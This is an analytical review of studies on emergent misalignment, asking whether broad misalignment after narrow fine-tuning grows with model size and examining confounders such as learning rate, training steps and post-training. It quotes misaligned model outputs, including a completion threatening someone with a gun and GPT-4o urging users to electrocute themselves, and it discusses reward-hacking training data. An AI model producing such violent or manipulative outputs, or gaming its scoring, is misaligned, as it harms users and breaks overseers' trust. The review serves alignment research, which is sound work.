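# Confounds in comparing how broadly fine-tuning generalizes across model sizes

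## Narrow fine-tuning, breadth and what a fair comparison of sizes holds equal

Narrow fine-tuning means further training an existing language model on examples of one restricted task or topic, such as answers to medical questions or short Python programs. Companies do it to give a general-purpose model a particular skill or style, but it often changes more than they intended. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may also start giving violent answers to questions unrelated to code. Breadth is the extent to which the trained behaviour appears on prompts outside the training domain. Several research groups have reported that breadth grows with model size. Size here means the number of parameters, which are the numbers that training sets (a "7B" model has seven billion).

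It is much less clear whether size is the cause. The large and the small model in a study usually differ in other ways. One may have learned the task more thoroughly, been trained at a different learning rate, or had more safety training from its developer. Any of these differences could affect breadth even if size had no effect.

### What happens in a fine-tuning run

A language model takes in a stretch of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and gives a probability to every possible next token. A training example pairs a prompt $x$ with a response $y$ that the experimenter wants, and the cross-entropy loss measures how far the model is from producing it:

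$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the response and $\theta$ is the parameters. The loss is zero if the model puts probability 1 on every correct token, and about 0.69 if it puts probability 1/2 on each. Experimenters usually leave the prompt out of the sum. For instance, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, compute the loss only on the assistant's responses, so their models learn to write the answers but not the questions.

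Training lowers this number in small steps. At each step, the software draws a batch of examples and computes the gradient, the direction of parameter change that would raise the loss fastest. It then moves the parameters a short way in roughly the opposite direction. The learning rate controls how far they move. One pass through the whole dataset is an epoch. A typical run is short. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, for example, trained each of their models for one epoch on 5,400 code examples in batches of 128, or 43 steps.

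Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's parameters. A very common alternative that takes less compute is to freeze them and train a LoRA adapter, a pair of small matrices whose product is added to the original weights. The adapter's rank sets its capacity, and a second number, alpha, sets how strongly it affects the model.

It also matters whether the models are base or instruct models. A base model has only been through pretraining, the long first phase of learning to predict text from the internet and elsewhere, so it continues whatever text it is given. An instruct model is a base model that has also had instruction tuning and chat post-training, in which the developer teaches it to answer requests and to refuse some of them. The two are awkward to compare because a base model may not treat a question as something to answer. Schreiber and Goldstein avoided this problem by using 240 unfinished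 sentences, which either kind of model can complete.

### Examples of breadth

One of those sentences was "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". After fine-tuning on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1, a model with 671 billion parameters, completed it with "end the friendship". After fine-tuning on insecure code, its completion began "track them down and confront them with a gun", though the sentence mentions neither code nor violence. This is emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful or hostile behaviour that follows fine-tuning on narrowly bad examples. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025, after training OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code. According to Domingues and colleagues, that model told users to electrocute themselves and argued for the eradication of humanity.

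Fine-tuning on harmless data can also generalize broadly. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) mentions a second experiment from 2025, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on outdated bird names. The model then behaved as if it were living in the nineteenth century, even on subjects other than birds. Old bird names are not unsafe, so damaged safety training alone cannot explain this result.

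The same persona can appear in quite small models. Ye and colleagues assembled many other datasets that induce it in a 1.7B-parameter model, then used one training recipe to fine-tune five more models, from 1B to 14B, on each dataset. For 85% of the datasets, the persona rose significantly above its starting rate in all five models. This result records only whether the rise was significant, so it doesn't show whether the effect is stronger at 14B than at 1B.

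More ordinary data can have similar effects. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained GPT-4.1 on 200 right-leaning answers to economics questions, all in dry academic prose, and found rightward shifts on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste. Answers on topics such as jigsaw puzzles barely changed. The paper defines breadth as the range of topics outside the training data on which the model's answers shift significantly, so a faint but significant shift across twenty topics counts as very broad.

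Most work on model size instead measures how often the behaviour appears. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) uses two rates for this. The in-domain rate is the share of held-out prompts from the training domain on which the model shows the trained behaviour. The out-of-domain rate is the same share for prompts from other domains. In this report, it also counts closely related behaviour, which is necessary for insecure code and threats with a gun. For a model trained on unsafe medical advice, the in-domain rate is the share of unsafe answers to new medical questions, and the out-of-domain rate is the share of unsafe answers to questions about, say, cooking or home repairs.

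### Three questions in one

The question "Do larger models generalize more broadly?" has at least three sensible interpretations, depending on what is held equal between the large and the small model.

The simplest comparison uses a fixed recipe, in which every model gets the same data, number of steps, learning rate and adapter settings. Domingues and colleagues do this with eight open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and thirteen datasets, always training for one epoch at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ with an adapter of rank 32. A fine-tuning provider needs this comparison because many customers accept the service's defaults. The researchers who discovered emergent misalignment also accepted the defaults. They explain in *Open problems in emergent misalignment*, a list of follow-up ideas, that their GPT-4o runs used one epoch and OpenAI's default settings. If a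 provider's larger model generalizes more broadly from narrow training under those defaults, the provider has a problem with that model, whatever the cause.

Using a fixed recipe to compare model sizes is less fair than it looks. Domingues and colleagues chose theirs so that differences in the results would come from the training data and not from the set-up. That works for comparing two datasets on one model. But when two models of different sizes are trained on one dataset, the same settings may affect them differently. A learning rate of $10^{-5}$ could suit one model and be too low for the other. Such an experiment can therefore show a trend across sizes only at $10^{-5}$, and checking whether the trend holds at other learning rates would require more runs.

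A developer who builds a product on a model will tune the recipe to suit it, so they will want to know how broadly each model generalizes under its own best recipe. The answer depends on how they define "best". If they choose a recipe only by performance on the narrow task, breadth plays no part in the choice. If they also test for side effects and reject the settings that cause them, they are selecting against breadth, and the comparison measures how well people can avoid it at each size.

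Schreiber and Goldstein come closest to this, though not very close. They use established scaling heuristics to estimate the best learning rate for each model rather than searching for it, and keep the adapter and number of epochs the same. A search would probably take too much compute. Domingues and colleagues' grid of eight models and thirteen datasets already takes 104 runs before any control runs, and trying five learning rates for each combination would raise that to 520.

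On the third reading, the question is whether a large model still generalizes more broadly than a small one when both have learned the narrow task equally well. This is the question a scientist of generalization cares about. Matching the models on learning means comparing checkpoints (saved states of a model during training) at which they show the same in-domain rate or have reached the same loss, however many steps each needed.

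Mukherjee and colleagues offer the best picture of what such a comparison can reveal. They trained five instruct models under many settings and found that the two rates lie close to a straight line once each goes through the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, which turns a rate into a position on the bell curve (50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1):

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

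The intercept $a$ and slope $b$ depend on the pair of domains. Surprisingly, they seem to depend little on the model, the learning rate or the length of training. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moves a model along the line.

Suppose, for illustration, that $a = -0.5$ and $b = 0.6$, and that a fixed recipe brings a small model to an in-domain rate of 50% and a large one to 84%. The line then gives out-of-domain rates of 31% and 54%, so under that recipe the larger model generalizes far more broadly. But because both models lie on the same line, their out-of-domain rates would be equal if they were trained to the same in-domain rate.

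In the real data, the line fits very well within the models that Mukherjee and colleagues fitted, with an $R^2$ (the share of the variation that the line accounts for) of at least 0.9 in all fourteen of the domain pairs that they present together. Predicting a model left out of the fit is a harder test, and there the median $R^2$ is 0.94 for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) but only 0.67 for unsafe advice. There are also exceptions, such as OLMo-3-7B, which has a slope of 0.16 when trained on unsafe advice about extreme sports and tested on medicine, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other four models.

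The bigger limitation is the narrow range of sizes. Of the five models, three are 7B, one is 8B and one is 14B. A shared line across these models is good evidence that learning rate and training length need not matter much once in-domain learning is equal, but it is weak evidence about a comparison between 7B and 671B.

### Confounders, mediators and measurement bias

A confounder is a factor that varies with model size and also affects breadth. If the experimenter happens to train the larger models for longer, and longer training increases breadth, breadth will rise with size in the results even if size has no effect. A mediator is a step through which size affects breadth. If larger models learn the narrow task faster, and better learning of the task increases breadth, faster learning is part of how size affects breadth.

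Mediators and confounders look the same in a table of correlations, because some third quantity increases with size and breadth increases with that quantity. To tell them apart, we can imagine swapping the small model for a large one from the same family and changing nothing else. Anything that changes as a result of the swap is a candidate mediator, while anything that changes only because researchers chose to treat the large model differently is a candidate confounder.

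On this test, the learning rate, the number of steps and the adapter are all confounders whenever they vary with size, because the experimenter sets them. The learning rate varied with size in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment. *Open problems in emergent misalignment* had already suggested trying full fine-tuning instead of LoRA, other learning rates, numbers of epochs and adapter ranks, and base models. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) complain that many claims about which datasets cause the most misalignment ignore simple settings like the learning rate, and the same criticism can be made of claims about model size.

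Post-training is also a confounder, but the model's developer controls it, and the experimenter can only choose among the available models. A developer may well post-train the largest model of a family more than the smallest, which could distort a size trend. Schreiber and Goldstein compared two versions of DeepSeek-V3.1. Training on insecure code lowered the post-trained version's alignment by 3.74 points on a ten-point scale (relative to a twin trained on secure code) and the base version's by 1.82. Both versions have 671 billion parameters, so size cannot explain the gap.

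Final loss is part confounder and part mediator, in proportions that vary from study to study. It depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, which researchers choose, but also on model size, since a larger model often fits the same examples better in the same number of steps.

There is decent evidence for the part of the mediating path that leads from loss to breadth. Zhang and colleagues found that in most of their runs, emergent misalignment increased roughly logarithmically as training loss fell. They also tried several learning-rate schedules on one model and one dataset, and none gave a clearly better-behaved model at an equal or lower loss. They did not compare model sizes, so evidence for the part from size to loss has to come from elsewhere. Their result is also consistent with loss only tracking how far training has moved the model, without itself affecting breadth.

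Besides loss, the ability to recognize flaws in the training data may mediate the effect of model size. In a comment under *Open problems in emergent misalignment*, a reader reported that a 7B Qwen model gave misaligned answers only a third as often as a 32B one, and suggested that small models are worse at recognizing insecure code. Examples whose flaws a model doesn't recognize would in effect be benign training data. The reader proposed a good test, teaching the small models beforehand what is wrong with each program to see if the gap closes. The comment gives no result, so this explanation remains a guess. Matching on loss might miss this mediator entirely, because a small model could learn to reproduce insecure code very accurately without recognizing that it is insecure.

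Measurement bias can distort the recorded breadth by an amount that depends on model size, even if the behaviour itself is the same. In most of these studies, another language model scores each answer. Domingues and colleagues point out that the resulting rates depend on the judge model, the cut-off scores and the handful of questions in the test. The rates can also mix misalignment with loss of ability. If fine-tuning makes small models ramble more often than large ones, the rule for discarding incoherent answers will affect the two sizes differently.

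Random variation between training runs can also look like a trend across model sizes. *Open problems in emergent misalignment* reports that models trained identically except for the random seed end up with different amounts of misalignment, and it recommends training at least a couple of models for every set-up. Domingues and colleagues used one seed per set-up. With only a few sizes to compare, one chance result at the large end is enough to change the slope of the trend.

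### Why a trend that vanishes at matched loss may still be real

The usual advice in statistics is to control for anything that might get in the way. With a mediator this advice goes wrong. Let $S$ be the logarithm (base 10) of model size, $Q$ the in-domain rate and $B$ the out-of-domain rate, both in percentage points, and suppose for simplicity that everything is linear:

$$Q = mS + \dots \qquad B = dS + kQ + \dots$$

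Each tenfold increase in size raises in-domain learning by $m$ points, and each point of in-domain learning adds $k$ points of breadth. The same increase in size also adds $d$ points of breadth by other routes. Substituting the first equation into the second gives a total effect of $d + km$ for each tenfold increase. Comparing models at equal $Q$ removes the $km$ term and leaves only $d$.

Suppose $m$ is 20, $k$ is 0.5 and $d$ is zero. Going from 7B to 70B then adds 10 points of breadth under a fixed recipe and none at matched learning. The 10-point difference is still real, and a provider that offers both models with the same defaults will see it in every customer's results. The matched comparison shows that it arises because the larger model learns more from the same data, while what it learns generalizes at the same rate as in the smaller model.

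In a second experiment, size has no effect on learning, but the experimenter trains the large model for three epochs and the small one for only one. The large model again learns more and shows more breadth, and the trend again vanishes once the models are matched on the narrow task. This time the trend is an artefact of the unequal training. The matched comparison gives the same result in both experiments, so it cannot distinguish between them. Doing so requires knowing why the in-domain rates differed, which means checking each model's training settings or, better, running the fixed recipe as well.

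Matching models on in-domain learning probably means training the small model for more steps or at a higher learning rate, so the training settings are no longer equal. If extra steps increase breadth in a way that in-domain learning doesn't capture, the small model will look broader than it should, and the comparison could hide a real effect of size. The results of Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that this is not a large worry for models between 7B and 14B, but that isn't a safe assumption for the much larger models in the size debate.

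A trend across model sizes that remains when learning is matched may have existed before fine-tuning. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) covers models fine-tuned to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. After fine-tuning, eight models of different sizes had similar losses on the kind of data they had trained on, between 0.509 and 0.537. On eighteen held-out experiments, their losses ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, and the largest model in each family was still the best. The larger models were already ahead on the held-out experiments before fine-tuning, and most of that lead persisted. Measuring how much of the difference came from fine-tuning requires subtracting each model's loss after fine-tuning from its starting loss.

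## The claim that larger models generalize more broadly

The team that discovered emergent misalignment also made the firmest claim about model size, in the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke et al., 2026), published in *Nature* in January. According to the paper's peer review file, they made it while defending the name "emergent misalignment" against a referee who called "emergent" hype and suggested "narrow-to-wide misalignment" instead. The team first replied that too many later papers already used the name. When that did not convince the referee, they turned to Wei and colleagues' 2022 definition, under which an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. To meet that definition, they had to show that emergent misalignment grows with size.

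Betley and colleagues base the claim on a few comparisons. After training on insecure code, GPT-4.1 gave more misaligned answers than GPT-4o or GPT-4.1-mini. Their article puts the rate at about 50% for GPT-4.1 and 20% for GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 gave very few misaligned answers, and GPT-4o-mini almost none. In 2025, Chua and colleagues and Taylor and colleagues both found more misalignment in Qwen3-32B than in Qwen3-8B, and Turner and colleagues found that it increased with size across several families of open models. OpenAI's large models also showed more misalignment than smaller open models.

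The team call these results "very consistent", which is a bit too strong. They acknowledge in the article, but not in the supplement, that the Gemma family was an exception to the trend in open models. Schreiber and Goldstein's own correlation over thirteen models supports the claim. However, they cite another study, of models from 1B to 32B, in which they read the larger models as less misaligned, though that correlation was not statistically significant ($p = 0.07$).

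### The argument from inferred intention

Betley and colleagues also give a reason to expect a size trend. Suppose a user asks for a function that saves an uploaded file, and the assistant returns code with a security hole and doesn't mention it. One interpretation of thousands of such examples is that the assistant wants to harm its users. A model that learns this during fine-tuning and applies it elsewhere will also give malicious advice about marriage or money. In the supplement, the team call this the best current explanation of emergent misalignment, but regard it as fairly advanced reasoning that would be "extremely surprising in weak models".

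Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. After the same narrow training, larger models show more emergent misalignment than smaller ones.
2. Size causes the difference, and not some other way in which the compared models differ.
3. Emergent misalignment happens because the model infers a malicious intention behind the data and carries it into other contexts.
4. Weak models can't make this inference, or make it badly.

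The team conclude that broad misalignment is a new capability that appears with scale. They never state that model size plays a causal role, but their conclusion depends on it. If they are right about inferred intention, that role would be more plausible even where the individual comparisons are messy.

The evidence for inferred intention comes from control experiments. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained a vulnerability and didn't mention it. They also trained models on the same insecure code but had the user explicitly ask for it, for example for teaching. These models did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on secure code. The insecure code alone therefore can't explain the broad misalignment in the first experiment, and they hypothesize that the assistant's perceived intent matters.

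The sceptical referee offered a simpler explanation, that a harmless request is just a strong cue that overrides whatever the model would otherwise generalize. The controls don't clearly rule this out. They also vary the data but not the model's size, so they provide no evidence about whether a small model could make the inference.

The team's replies in the peer review file make the link to size look weaker. The team strongly disagreed when the referee suggested that the model "just infers a latent objective". They wrote that the bad behaviour was too varied to serve any objective and that follow-up studies of the models' internals pointed to persona traits instead. One of those studies, by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, found that training on insecure code strengthens a "toxic persona" feature, which then becomes active on requests unrelated to code. An intention to harm isn't quite an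 objective, so the team don't contradict themselves outright. But if fine-tuning mostly strengthens a persona that the model already has from pretraining, it is much less obvious that this requires advanced reasoning. The article leaves the cause of emergent misalignment as an open question.

There is also direct evidence that weak models can generalize in this way. The team told the referees that every model in the follow-up studies, the smallest of which had 0.5B parameters, showed emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein trained twelve open models, the smallest with 4B parameters, on reckless medical advice, and all twelve became significantly more misaligned on their alignment test. Some of that increase is probably in-domain behaviour, because the test includes prompts about harm and human safety. Ye and colleagues induced the nineteenth-century persona in a 1.7B model using data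 that never states the persona.

Small and large models may differ in how well they recognize harmful training data. Bad medical advice is obviously harmful, but a model has to know something about security to see what is wrong with insecure code. The premise that weak models miss the harm could therefore be true for code and false for medicine.

Small models may show less misalignment because they can't detect the errors in the training data. Fine-tuning a small model on subtle errors and on obvious ones would test this better than measuring another pair of misalignment rates. According to the peer review file, Wang and colleagues found that subtle errors cause slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, in work on GPT-4o and o3-mini. If the explanation is right, that order should reverse in a small enough model. If subtle errors cause just as much misalignment there as obvious ones, the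 size gap needs some other explanation.

### Size, ability and generation in OpenAI's models

Betley and colleagues write in the article that misalignment depends on model ability, but the heading in the supplement uses the word "size". Ability and size are hard to tell apart in OpenAI's models because their parameter counts are not public. Schreiber and Goldstein put GPT-4o at 200 billion parameters, but that is an outside estimate by Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI. The title of his essay, *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, is a good reason not to assume that a newer model is larger.

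People outside OpenAI can say little with confidence about how GPT-4.1 differs from GPT-4o, except that it is newer. It may be larger, but it may also have had better pretraining data or different post-training. Comparisons with GPT-3.5 have the same problem, and that older model could well have more parameters than GPT-4o-mini. These comparisons show that misalignment rose from one generation to the next, but they can't show that having more parameters caused the increase.

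The two comparisons with mini models are better, since each pairs a large and a small model from the same generation. But generation may also matter. Schreiber and Goldstein quote a rate of about 20% for GPT-4.1-mini, from a study of a method for preventing emergent misalignment, which is roughly the rate Betley and colleagues report for GPT-4o. If the two studies used similar data and questions, which is uncertain, a newer small model was about as misaligned as an older large one.

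Random variation between runs is less of a worry here than in most of this literature, because the team evaluated ten fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o and eight each of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5. However, they evaluated only three each of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini.

The weaker models showed almost no misalignment, but this result depends on how the team asked the questions. When they required answers formatted as Python strings, misaligned answers became more common in all their insecure-code models, including ones that had seemed unaffected under the original wording. The ordinary questions had apparently failed to reveal some broad misalignment.

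### What a closed fine-tuning service hides

With an open model, the experimenter chooses the whole training recipe and can publish it. OpenAI lists batch size, number of epochs and a learning-rate multiplier as the three settings for a supervised fine-tuning job, and customers can leave each on automatic. Customers can't tell from these settings whether the service trains a LoRA adapter or all the weights, or what rank an adapter has.

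The learning-rate multiplier is the biggest problem for comparing sizes, because it scales a base rate that the experimenter doesn't know. Suppose the service uses a base rate of $10^{-5}$ for one model and $10^{-4}$ for another. A multiplier of 2 then gives $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and $2 \times 10^{-4}$. The experimenter would record the same multiplier for both jobs, even though one model trains at ten times the learning rate of the other.

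Learning rate can greatly affect how broadly fine-tuning generalizes. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o on insecure code at 0.03 times the default learning rate, the alignment gap between it and a matched model trained on secure code shrank from 2.38 to 0.56 points, while the insecure-code model kept 97.7% of its performance on the narrow task. No two defaults would plausibly differ by nearly that much, so the result shows only that learning rate could distort the comparison. Developers commonly give larger models lower learning rates, and if OpenAI's defaults follow that practice, they would tend to hide a size effect rather than create one.

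The middle of a training run is also hard to observe. Schreiber and Goldstein write that the service returns only the final model. They tried splitting the dataset and training on the pieces in turn, but small pieces had no measurable effect and large ones skipped the important transitions. OpenAI's documentation includes a command for listing a job's checkpoints, so their description may be out of date or too strong. But if the service saves checkpoints only at the end of an epoch, they don't show the middle of a one-epoch run.

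Rerunning the experiments could settle some of this, but there is limited time left to do it. OpenAI notified developers of changes to its self-serve fine-tuning on 7 May 2026. A post on its developer forum, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, quotes a company email saying that existing active customers can start new training jobs only until 6 January 2027.

### The two Qwen3 comparisons

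The Qwen3 models avoid several of these problems. Their weights are open, their sizes are known, and the 8B and 32B models belong to the same family and generation.

Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law and security. Qwen3 models can write out their reasoning before they answer, but the researchers turned this off when they trained Qwen3-32B. Schreiber and Goldstein report Chua and colleagues' results on medical data as about 42% misaligned answers for Qwen3-32B and between 0% and 9% for Qwen3-8B. That would be a very large gap for a fourfold difference in size.

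However, Betley and colleagues told their referees that the medical rate for Qwen3-32B in the same study was 18%, with 14% for security and 5% for law. The two accounts may draw on different questions or different versions of the model, but neither explains the discrepancy. If 18% is the right figure to compare with the 8B model's, the gap falls from 33–42 percentage points to 9–18. The larger model would still have the higher rate, but it would be unwise to base an estimate of the size effect on either number.

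The choice of data matters at least as much. Schreiber and Goldstein report that Chua and colleagues found no emergent misalignment in Qwen3-32B after training on insecure code. But Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an earlier model of the same size, became misaligned on insecure code in Betley and colleagues' experiments. A size threshold can't explain this difference, so whether insecure code misaligns a 32B model must depend on the model, and possibly on the training recipe.

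Taylor and colleagues trained models on reward hacking, in which the assistant exploits flaws in the scoring of its work instead of doing the task well. The tasks themselves were harmless. Betley and colleagues cite the study as finding more misalignment in the 32B model than in the 8B model, while Schreiber and Goldstein describe the effect as weak or absent in both. Both descriptions can be true, but a difference between a weak effect and no effect is only weak evidence of a trend with model size.

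### The comparisons side by side

The table shows what was equal in each comparison. "Not given" means that the setting does not appear in the *Nature* article, its supplement, its peer review file, or Schreiber and Goldstein's account.

| Comparison | Training data | Misaligned answers | Sizes | Family and generation | Epochs, learning rate and adapter | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
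| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o | Insecure code | About 50% and about 20% | Undisclosed, order unknown | Different generations | One epoch at default settings for GPT-4o, not given for GPT-4.1; actual learning rate and adapter hidden | Undisclosed |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini | Insecure code | More in GPT-4.1 | Undisclosed, order clear from the names | Same | Epochs not given; actual learning rate and adapter hidden | Undisclosed |
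| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Insecure code | About 20% and almost none | Undisclosed, order clear from the names | Same | One epoch at default settings for GPT-4o, not given for GPT-4o-mini; actual learning rate and adapter hidden | Undisclosed |
| GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 | Insecure code | About 20% and very few | Undisclosed, order unknown | Different generations | One epoch at default settings for GPT-4o, not given for GPT-3.5; actual learning rate and adapter hidden | Undisclosed |
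| Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B (Chua and colleagues) | Bad medical advice | About 42% or 18%, and 0–9% | Known | Same | Not given for either size | Same developer; whether the recipe was equal is not given |
| Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B (Taylor and colleagues) | Reward hacking | Weak or absent in both, more in 32B | Known | Same | Not given for either size | Same developer; whether the recipe was equal is not given |
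| OpenAI's large models and smaller open models | Several datasets | More in OpenAI's models | Known only for the open models | Different families | Hidden for OpenAI's models, chosen by the experimenters for the open ones | Different developers |

Four of the seven rows compare models within one family and generation, and in all four the larger model was more misaligned. This is the best evidence on the list, because unequal settings are unlikely to have made the larger model look more misaligned every time by chance. But the four comparisons are not independent. Betley and Owain Evans co-wrote the *Nature* paper and both Qwen3 studies, so a shared habit in training or scoring could have affected all of them.

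The table's biggest omission is how well each model learned the narrow task. Betley and colleagues report that the fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code in more than 80% of validation cases, but they give no such figure for GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4.1 in the article or the supplement. If GPT-4o-mini did so in only 40% of cases, for example, it may have been less misaligned simply because it had learned less from the data. The comparisons therefore don't show whether a larger model generalizes more broadly from the same amount of learning.

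## Training steps and the point at which training stops

Two models can take the same number of training steps and still be at different stages of learning. One may learn the narrow task in the first fifth of the run and spend the rest training on examples it can already imitate, while the other may still be learning the task when the data run out. If broad misalignment develops mostly after a model has learned the task, the faster learner will look more misaligned at the end, even if size has no effect of its own.

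Suppose a run lasts $K$ steps, a model learns the task at step $\tau$, and each later step adds $g$ points of misalignment:

$$B = g\,(K - \tau)$$

For example, in a 40-step run with $g = 0.1$, a large model that learns the task at step 8 would end with 3.2 points, and a small one that learns it at step 32 would end with 0.8. Both misalign at the same rate, but the final results would make the large model look four times as misaligned. Stopping each model eight steps after it learned the task would give 0.8 for both.

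The extra steps are a mediator if the large model learns sooner because of its size, but a confounder if it learns sooner because the experimenter gave it a higher learning rate.

### Thirteen models and one schedule

Schreiber and Goldstein ran the largest test of the size claim so far. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and twelve open models of 4B to 671B parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS families. They trained a rank-32 adapter on each open model for 43 steps, in separate runs on insecure and secure code, and repeated both runs with a second random seed.

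Each trained model then completed the 240 unfinished sentences three times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The effect is the secure model's average score minus the insecure model's, which removes whatever damage any fine-tuning on code would have done. The prompts were new partly because the eight questions in the original emergent misalignment study were picked after the fact for their interesting answers. GPT-4o's misalignment rate was 20% on those eight questions but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

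Across the thirteen models, the effect correlated with size at $r = 0.67$ ($p = 0.012$), where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation was 0.76 when the effect was measured by counting badly misaligned completions instead of averaging scores. It was 0.90 across the twelve open models when they were trained on reckless medical advice.

After training on code, only two of the twelve open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B) and Qwen3-235B, showed a statistically significant effect on both seeds. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore suggest that emergent misalignment doesn't reliably appear below a threshold of around 200B parameters.

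I don't think the threshold holds up.

Llama-3.1-70B missed the "consistent" label only because one of its seeds had $p = 0.051$, and its average effect (about 1.5 points) was larger than Qwen3-235B's (about 1.1). Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which became misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code in Betley and colleagues' experiments, also has far fewer than 200B parameters.

### How far the correlation depends on a few models

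Schreiber and Goldstein write that their small sample rules out firm causal claims, and that the correlation could reflect differences between model families or come from "the two largest models", meaning DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o. Those two have the largest effects, but GPT-4o isn't one of the largest models by their own estimate of its size, 200B.

The comparison also depends on how parameters are counted. Seven of the twelve open models are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many sub-networks and a router sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3.1 has 671B parameters in total but uses about 37B for each token. Schreiber and Goldstein count the total, reasoning that all the parameters may influence what emerges in fine-tuning. That is reasonable, but the active count, the number of parameters used per token, better reflects the computation per token and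 ranks the models quite differently. The two 70B Llama models are the largest in the study by active count because they use all their parameters for every token.

The correlations below were calculated for this report from each model's average effect over the available seeds. The active parameter counts are those published by the developers: 37B for both DeepSeek models, 22B for Qwen3-235B, 3.3B for the two Qwen3-30B models, 5.1B for GPT-OSS-120B and 3.6B for GPT-OSS-20B. OpenAI has not published a count for GPT-4o, so the rows for active parameters exclude it.

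| Models | Parameters | $r$ with size | $r$ with log of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 | Total | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 11, without DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o | Total | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 10, also without DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | Total | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 12 open models | Total | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| 12 open models | Active | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 11 open models, without DeepSeek-V3.1 | Active | 0.46 | 0.58 |

The first row doesn't reproduce the published 0.67, and nothing in the paper explains why. The mismatch favours the size claim, but it is a reason to treat all these figures as rough.

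Removing the two largest effects weakens the correlation less than Schreiber and Goldstein's warning might suggest, but the remaining correlation depends heavily on DeepSeek-V3.1-Base. Without that model as well, the correlation is about 0.5, which is not statistically significant with ten models. Switching to active parameters weakens the correlation by a similar amount on the plain scale. On the log scale, the correlation for the twelve open models falls to 0.58, which is borderline significant.

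The uncertainty about GPT-4o's size doesn't affect the correlation much. Across the thirteen models, the correlation is 0.74 if GPT-4o is assumed to have 100B parameters and 0.81 if it is assumed to have 1,000B.

Comparisons within a family avoid some of these problems. Among the Qwen3 instruct models, the effect rises from zero at 4B to about 0.3 at 30B and 1.1 at 235B. It also rises between the Llama-3.1 base models, from 0.07 at 8B (on one seed) to 1.5 at 70B. The Llama instruct models show no increase, with 0.20 at 8B and −0.02 at 70B, though the 70B model is from a later release. GPT-OSS goes from −0.97 at 20B to 0.23 at 120B, but neither model had a significant effect on either seed. A size trend is therefore plausible in two families, but the evidence comes from very few models.

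### On code, misalignment comes late

Schreiber and Goldstein saved about eight checkpoints per run and tested each for both misalignment and insecure coding. They measured learning with a code security score $C$, which falls as the model learns to write insecure code:

$$\text{task progress} = \frac{C_{\text{initial}} - C_{\text{current}}}{C_{\text{initial}} - C_{\text{final}}} \times 100$$

They call a checkpoint safe if the insecure model is not significantly less aligned than its secure twin, and they looked for the latest safe checkpoint in each run. The table covers the seven runs that ended with significant misalignment.

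| Model and seed | Last safe step (of 40) | Task progress by then | Effect at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 100 | 8 | 93.3% | 3.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 200 | 8 | 100% | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, seed 200 | 36 | 98.5% | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-235B, seed 100 | 24 | 96.6% | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-235B, seed 200 | 12 | 75.1% | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, seed 200 | 28 | 87.2% | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base, seed 200 | 32 | 100% | 1.00 |

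On average, the models had made 93% of their progress on the task by the last safe checkpoint. In five of the seven runs, stopping there would have kept at least 90% of that progress. The paper's title, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, is based on these results.

The same checkpoints show that the models learned at different speeds, though all trained for 40 steps. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned nearly everything by step 8, so four-fifths of its training came after that point. On seed 100, Llama-3.1-70B had learned none of the task by step 12. But the order doesn't simply follow model size, because Llama-3.1-8B had finished learning by step 20 on one seed. The learning rates also varied between models, which could account for some of the differences in speed.

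Extra steps don't explain the size of the effects very well either. Qwen3-235B trained for 28 steps after its last safe checkpoint on seed 200 and ended with an effect of 1.21. Llama-3.1-70B had 12 such steps and ended with 2.06. If all models shared a single rate $g$, Qwen3-235B should have had the larger effect.

Betley and colleagues are much less hopeful about early stopping and doubt that such a simple intervention would work. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, they trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on secure and insecure code with several seeds and tested it every ten steps. The two groups began to differ in their coding before step 40 and in their alignment at around step 40. The insecure group's coding performance kept improving after that, so stopping at step 40 would lose some coding performance.

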